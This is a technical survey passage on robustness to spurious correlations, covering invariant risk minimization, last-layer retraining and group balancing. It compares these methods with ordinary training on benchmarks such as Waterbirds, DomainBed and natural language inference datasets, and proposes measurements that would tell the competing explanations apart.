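The constraint comes from a fairness criterion called Equal Opportunity. In a loan decision, it would require qualified applicants from two groups to receive the same average score.

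A short calculation shows why the constraint removes the spurious feature. Apart from noise, $w_e$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_e \mu_s$, so the average output for label 1 in environment $e$ is

$$(v_1 + v_2)\, r_c^2 + \theta_e\, (v_1 \theta_1 + v_2 \theta_2)\, r_s^2 .$$

If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ, the two averages are equal only when $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, that is, when the combined classifier has no overlap with the spurious direction.

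When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, the solution is $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$, and the algorithm uses only the second environment's classifier. In the earlier numerical example with 800 and 100 training examples, that classifier is an average of 50 examples. If the last step found the weights exactly, the resulting classifier would be right about 76% of the time in every environment. The average of all 100 examples reached 84%, so splitting the data lowers accuracy in this example.

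Similar environments make the problem harder. With $\theta_2 = 0.9$, the weights are $-0.9$ and 1, so nine tenths of the core signal cancels too, but the noise of both classifiers remains. Wald and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1. It also requires enough examples in the smaller environment, whose size is $N_{\min}$, and $r_c^2/\sigma^2$ must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}$, multiplied by a factor that grows as the target error shrinks. The spurious signal must also be strong enough for the constraint to detect it in the noise. Under these conditions, the robust error is below the target with high probability. Most earlier guarantees for invariance methods assumed unlimited data, while this one holds for finite samples.

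The guarantee does not contradict the impossibility theorem because the combined classifier does not separate the training data. In simulations, Wald and colleagues replaced the constraint in the last step with the VREx penalty, which had failed on the full high-dimensional model.

### The Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues also tried the idea on Waterbirds, grouping images by background and measuring the gap in false-negative rates. They used logistic regression on random features from a frozen ResNet-18, as Sagawa and colleagues had in 2020, and trained each model with and without the MinDiff penalty. The penalty reduced the gap for the ordinary model until it began to fit all the training data, at about 1,000 features.

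For the two-phase version, they trained one classifier on images with water backgrounds and another on images with land backgrounds. They then fitted the two weights that combine the classifiers, with MinDiff in the loss. The penalty reduced the gap by only 20% on average, and the reduction did not depend on the number of features.

The test differs from the analysed algorithm mainly in using the whole training set for both phases, since the penalty already depended on few examples and splitting would have left even fewer. It therefore cannot show whether holding out data helps. The results more likely improved because two weights cannot fit thousands of labels. The test may still have kept some of the benefit of held-out data, because the classifier for the other background also scores each image without having trained on it.

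### Retraining the last layer

The training of a deep network can be split in a similar way. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), first trains a network with ERM on all the training data. It then discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small, separate set of examples in which all groups are the same size, leaving the feature extractor unchanged.

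This can work only if ERM has learned the invariant feature as well as the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the background with plain grey at test time. An ERM network trained on data where the background matched the bird in 95% of the images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the background always matched the bird in training, the accuracies were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The networks had evidently learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer relied too much on the background.

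The table compares worst-group test accuracy on four benchmarks. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or neutral, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

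DFR roughly matches GroupDRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation data and GroupDRO needs them for the whole training set. DFR can still overfit because the balanced set is small relative to the number of features, so Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that favours sparse weights and averaged the last layers trained on ten balanced subsets.

They also found that training a new last layer works better on new examples than on reused training examples. Memorization could explain this. If the network has already fitted an image, the image's features may encode its label, so a new last layer can fit the label without using the bird.

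Last-layer retraining cannot recover what the extractor has not learned. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a simple spurious digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit matched the label in every training image. They could not decode the photograph's class well from the features. On realistic medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

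### Held-out data or balanced data

Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data, which suggested that using unseen examples helps in itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is because of neural collapse, in which the network compresses the training examples of each class to nearly the same features. They expected neural collapse to affect the training examples but not the held-out ones, so that gradient descent on the held-out examples would find a more robust large-margin classifier.

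The experiments did not support this. Neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on four benchmarks, and the last layer converged to the largest-margin classifier extremely slowly. The margin also predicted group accuracy poorly. These findings weaken margin-based explanations for networks trained for the usual time, but they do not affect the theorems about the limit.

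Hill and colleagues concluded that last-layer retraining works mainly because the held-out set has better group balance. When the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on ERM. The earlier gains came from methods that balance groups indirectly. For example, CelebA is about 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Weighting the two hair-colour classes equally raises the share of blond men to about 3%, without gender labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to held-out examples when the ERM network assigns their correct label a low probability, and these are often from minority groups.

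This result concerns the ordinary loss, and Hill and colleagues did not test an invariance penalty on held-out data. Using the spurious feature still lowers the ordinary loss on unbalanced held-out data. An invariance penalty computed on the same data would be positive for a model that depends on this feature, as long as the retrained layer cannot fit the data perfectly. The result therefore does not contradict the two-phase approach, but it shows that held-out examples alone are not enough.

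Balancing can also help without held-out data. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) discarded training examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Large networks trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1% on CelebA, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the data. The average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better in the worst group.

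Their explanation is that memorizing examples increases the weight norm. In their linear model, each example has its own noise vector of squared length $\sigma_{noise}^2$, nearly perpendicular to the others, and memorizing an example adds about $1/\sigma_{noise}^2$ to the squared weight norm. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisier core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all the examples. Training favours small norms, so it leads to the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. In a balanced set, half the examples contradict the spurious feature, so using it no longer gives a smaller norm. Their theorem covers only the extreme case where at most about one example in 2,000 belongs to a minority group. In that case, the largest-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds.

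Whether to discard examples or reweight them depends on how close the model is to a perfect fit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse last-layer retraining with fewer features than examples, where the data are often not separable and weights still have an effect. They study imbalance between two classes and write $\delta$ for the number of features per example and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ for the shares of the rare and the common class. For Gaussian data and the squared loss, the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

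$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left( \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1 \right) \frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta} .$$

The usual weight is only the first term, the ratio of the class shares. With a rare class of 20% and one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. With a signal strength of 2, we can calculate from their equations that the error rate of the worse class is 9.4% without weights, 5.7% with a weight of 4, 5.5% with a weight of 7 and 9.1% after discarding examples from the common class. Weighting is better than discarding here, but the correction adds little. When $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, no weight can equalize the errors. With a rare class of 10%, this happens at one feature for every five examples, far fewer features than the model needs to fit arbitrary labels.

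Group balancing needs more information than invariance penalties do. On Colored MNIST, a balanced subset consists of the 7,500 images whose colour contradicts the label and about 7,500 of the others, so selecting it requires the colour of every image. IRM requires only each image's environment label. Making the two environments equal in size would not balance the groups, because colour agrees with the label in most images of both.

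## Do invariance methods match empirical risk minimization on larger benchmarks?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a spurious feature in the data and reversed it at test time. On larger image and text datasets without a planted feature, IRM and similar methods have mostly scored about the same as ERM or slightly worse. Lin and colleagues attribute the negative results for deep models mainly to overfitting. This is plausible, but few of the large comparisons measured how closely the models fitted their training data, and at least one of the ties with ERM has a different cause.

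### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed for image classifiers that have to work in an environment absent from training, and compared ERM with 13 other methods on seven datasets. Each environment in a dataset served in turn as the test set, while the models trained on the rest. Each method got 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. On the five datasets not derived from MNIST, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

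Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ways of choosing among the 20 models. Training-domain validation ("val." in the table) selects the model with the highest accuracy on images held out from the training environments. Test-domain validation ("test") uses images from the test environment, which a practitioner would not have, so they do not accept it as a valid benchmark. It is still useful for finding out how good the best of the 20 models was.

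| Dataset | Images | ERM, val. | IRM, val. | VREx, val. | ERM, test | IRM, test | VREx, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 9,991 | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
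| Office-Home (household objects) | 15,588 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Terra Incognita (animals at camera traps) | 24,788 | 46.1% | 47.6% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 586,575 | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average and that no improvement was statistically significant. The one-point claim is slightly too strong, because CORAL, the best method overall, led ERM by 1.8 points under a criterion that sets aside one training environment at a time. Its lead was 0.9 points under training-domain validation.

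The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of training method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, so a new method could easily show a gain over a weak ERM baseline. *ERM++* (2023) outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed just by tuning ERM further.

### Model selection and the tie on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by half a point under training-domain validation and by 10 points under test-domain validation. Both criteria are applied to the same 20 trained models, so some of the IRM runs did learn to use digit shape. Training-domain validation does not select these runs because it measures accuracy on new images from the two environments where colour is usually right, and there the colour rule beats the shape rule. A run in which the penalty failed therefore scores higher than one in which it worked. The near-tie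 here comes mostly from model selection, and memorization is not needed to explain it.

The average also hides where the methods differ, because only one of DomainBed's three set-ups tests reliance on colour. In the other two, the training data include the environment where colour is usually wrong. Colour is then right for only about half of the pooled images, so ERM learns shape without an invariance penalty and reaches 71.7% and 72.9%. In the set-up that does test reliance on colour, ERM scores 10.0% and IRM 10.2%. If IRM stays near 73% in the other two, its average of 67.7% under test-domain validation corresponds to about 57% in this one.

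IRM trails ERM on the other six datasets even under test-domain validation, so model selection does not explain those gaps. The gap is largest on DomainNet, at 7 points under one selection criterion and 13 under the other. A vanished penalty would leave ordinary training and about the same accuracy as ERM, so the penalty was probably still active on DomainNet and interfered with learning. Without DomainNet, IRM's average deficit under training-domain validation shrinks from 1.2 points to about a quarter of a point.

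### Natural language inference

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM in increasingly natural settings. The task was natural language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Large datasets for this task contain shortcuts. For example, negation words in the hypothesis often occur with contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences often occurs with entailment.

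They started with an artificial language of one-letter sentences in which an added letter indicated the label. Next they used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs written by people, and inserted a token that agreed with the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. Finally they used the natural shortcuts in SNLI and MultiNLI. To create environments, they trained a model on only the shortcut, sorted the examples by whether its prediction was right, and mixed the two groups in different proportions. The table gives results on test examples where the shortcut indicates the wrong label. The last row is an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, and the others are accuracies.

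| Text and shortcut | Network | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text, added letter | Small network | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| SNLI, inserted token | BERT | 79.2% | 83.5% | 4.3 points |
| SNLI, clues in the hypothesis | BERT | 62.6% | 65.1% | 2.5 points |
| MultiNLI, word overlap | BERT | 62.7% | 64.1% | 1.5 points |

On the natural shortcuts, the standard deviation of IRMv1's results across random seeds was 2 to 4 points, about as large as its lead, or larger. It also lost 1 to 2 points on examples without a shortcut. On two outside test sets for natural shortcuts, it did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

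One reason for the shrinking lead is that the spurious feature hurt ERM less than it does on Colored MNIST. A BERT model trained without the inserted token scored 88.9% on the same test, so the token lowered ERM's accuracy by about 10 points, and IRMv1 recovered 4 of them. The sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the token only 80%, so ERM gains little by relying on the token. On Colored MNIST, color predicts the training labels better than digit shape does.

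Dranker and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the share of examples containing the shortcut and the strength of its correlation with the label. IRMv1 did best when all three were high. ERM beat it when the shortcuts were natural and there was little data. The effect of sample size is consistent with memorization, but also with a noisy penalty estimate, as in the earlier regression experiment. Some IRMv1 runs on the smaller datasets underfit instead of memorizing, with near-chance accuracy on both training and validation data.

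### Tests with pretrained models since 2025

These results are several years old, and newer ones are more varied. In the 2025 tests from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, IRMv1 roughly tied with ERM on PACS and VLCS, despite its large lead on Colored MNIST.

In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues found large gains for IRMv1 with a linear classifier on a frozen language model, but their results suggest that the gains disappear when the shortcut is not the better predictor in training. On a news-classification task with an inserted word as the shortcut, ERM scored 80.7% under the shift when the training labels were clean, and IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ scored 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, which made the shortcut the better predictor, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRMv1 reached 80.5%. In the biographies experiment, IRMv1 gained 43.9 points on pairs of similar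 professions, where the text gives fewer clues besides gender, and 26.9 points on dissimilar pairs.

In a less artificial test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name usually went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, and a pretrained model may already associate the names with particular kinds of film. With $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 scored 74.5% on the pooled test data and ERM 73.9%, nearly a tie. With $\lambda = 100$ it fell to 70.4%, but it relied on the names much less:

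| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Comparing pooled accuracy would miss this difference. Similarly, two models could tie on a benchmark such as DomainBed even if one is more invariant but less accurate on ordinary examples.

The study has two weaknesses. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ by accuracy on the shifted data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would count as test-domain validation. They also state that every IRMv1 setting beat ERM in this search, but their table shows ERM ahead in all twelve settings with a confounder (a hidden common cause of the label and the shortcut), where it beats $\lambda = 100$ by 2 to 5 points. In the main results, IRMv1 instead leads in the confounder settings by 7 to 46 points. The search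 may have used a milder shift, which would explain the discrepancy.

Other work on text is consistent with the 2021 results. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, WILDS, a benchmark paper on naturally occurring shifts, found no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training. An invariant training objective for language models gave clearer benefits in controlled bias-removal experiments than on broad, mixed collections of text.

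### Did the networks memorize their training data?

Networks could plausibly fit the training data almost perfectly on several DomainBed datasets. Training on three of the four PACS environments uses about 6,000 images, while a ResNet-50 has over 20 million weights, or several thousand per image. But DomainBed's result tables contain only test accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty vanished or failed to help for some other reason.

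*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) tested invariance methods on large networks. The released code covers five methods, including IRMv1, InvRat and REx, on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The penalty curves that Lin and Zhang published a year later in the BIRM paper come from Colored MNIST, so they do not show that the penalty vanished on natural images.

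*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment with a model that has far too few weights to memorize the labels, a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. The data came from Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task was to detect tumours in patches from a hospital absent from training. IRM had a test error of 8.1%, ERM 7.7%, and ERM without weight decay 7.0%. So IRM and ERM can perform similarly even when the model cannot memorize. The evidence is limited because the penalty weight was only 5, too low for IRMv1 to favour the shape rule even on Colored MNIST.

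| Study | Trained part of the model | IRM compared with ERM | Training loss or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Whole ResNet-50 | Level or behind on natural images | Absent from the result tables |
| Dranker and colleagues | Whole BERT | Ahead by 1.5 to 4.3 points | Absent from the main text for BERT |
| Galstyan and colleagues | Linear classifier | Level on Camelyon17 | Error on held-out patches instead |
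| Grunenwald and colleagues | Linear classifier | Ahead by 6.9 to 58.1 points in the main tests | Not in the main results, but the classifier is too small to memorize |

None of these four studies reports a training loss or a penalty near zero. The 2025 evaluation reports a penalty near zero, but on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 far outperformed ERM. Memorization could therefore explain the ties on natural data, but nobody has yet confirmed this with these measurements.

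### Rival explanations

**IRM may fail even with unlimited data.** *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a nonlinear predictor that can cause failures without memorization, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes a gap between IRMv1 and full IRM that can do the same. More data or a smaller network would not necessarily fix either problem.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, add that IRM's performance can degrade dramatically when the spurious feature correlates strongly with the label. Dranker and colleagues' results only partly fit this. With natural shortcuts, IRMv1 got worse as the correlation grew, but ERM got worse faster, so most IRMv1 runs improved relative to ERM.

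**The benchmark may contain no reversed spurious feature.** In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably gives no information about how they map to labels. A sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same label. If one function is correct for all the environments, ERM can target it too, and an invariance penalty has nothing to remove. The difficulty is then recognizing dogs in an unfamiliar style. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest part of the error in well-performing models came from features that no linear classifier could use to separate tumour from healthy tissue in the unseen hospital.

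They also criticize the datasets. Two of DomainBed's seven use MNIST digits, and four combine unrelated collections with similar labels. They consider only Terra Incognita realistic, but the mix of animals there differs strongly between locations. This difference can make IRM penalize the right feature. Suppose a shape detector is right for 90% of cows and 90% of camels. If half the animals in a place are cows, 90% of the animals it labels as cows are cows. If only a fifth are cows, that share drops to 69%. The best classifier on top of the detector therefore differs between the two places, even though the detector is equally accurate in both. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class shares constant in their experiments.

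**The methods may need better tuning.** Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some methods might improve on ERM with stronger implementations. They drew IRM's $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so only about 7 of the 20 settings would typically exceed 1,000. Above that level, the results of Lin and colleagues on Colored MNIST no longer depended on $\lambda$. Each of these settings also needed a suitable learning rate and time to switch the penalty on. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials brought no significant improvement.

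Batch size is another possible explanation. For the photographic datasets, the hyperparameter search used batches of 8 to 45 images per environment. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's gradient is only ±0.087. The shape rule's gradient is zero on average, but its estimate from 32 images has a standard deviation of about 0.084. The two rules are therefore hard to distinguish from a single batch of this size, and training has to average out the noise over many steps.

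### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful measurement is the penalty on new data from the training environments. It should be clearly positive if a network has memorized its training set and relies on a spurious feature.

The raw IRMv1 penalty would be misleading, though, because it also increases when a network is overconfident. If a network classifies by digit shape, has memorized its flipped training labels and outputs 10 or −10 on new images, it gets 25% of them wrong in each environment, so its squared gradient is about 6. A network that classifies by colour, with outputs of the same size, has squared gradients of only 4 and 1 in the two environments. We can correct for this by first rescaling each network's outputs by a single multiplier, shared across environments and fitted to the pooled held-out data. The penalty then falls to about zero for the shape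 network and to 0.0075 in each environment for the colour network.

The measurement would need little data. With 400 held-out images per environment, the difference between the colour network's two gradients is about four standard errors from zero. DomainBed already holds out a fifth of every environment, which is about 500 images each on PACS. Detecting a weaker spurious feature would take more images.

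The explanations predict different results for an IRM-trained model:

| Explanation | Training loss | Penalty on training data | Rescaled penalty on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Near zero | Near zero | Positive |
| Nonlinear predictor that fails only far from the training data | Can be well above zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Gap between IRMv1 and full IRM | Can be well above zero | Near zero | Near zero, but separate classifiers for each environment lower the held-out loss |
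| No reversed spurious feature | Any value | Small | Small, and also small for ERM |
| Poor tuning | Often higher than ERM's | Often still positive | Often positive |

A useful first test is to compute ERM's invariance penalty on held-out data. If it is close to zero, an invariance method has little to correct on that benchmark, and a tie is the expected result. If it is clearly positive, a second test is to repeat the comparison with frozen features and a properly tuned penalty. If memorization caused the original tie, IRM should then outperform ERM.

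Testing on held-out data from the training environments does not reveal every shortcut. Galstyan and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit class has a different random colour in each environment. A network can learn which colours go with which digit in the training environments and classify new images from them without error, so its loss and its penalty are zero on held-out data too. On unseen environments, the error was usually above 80%.
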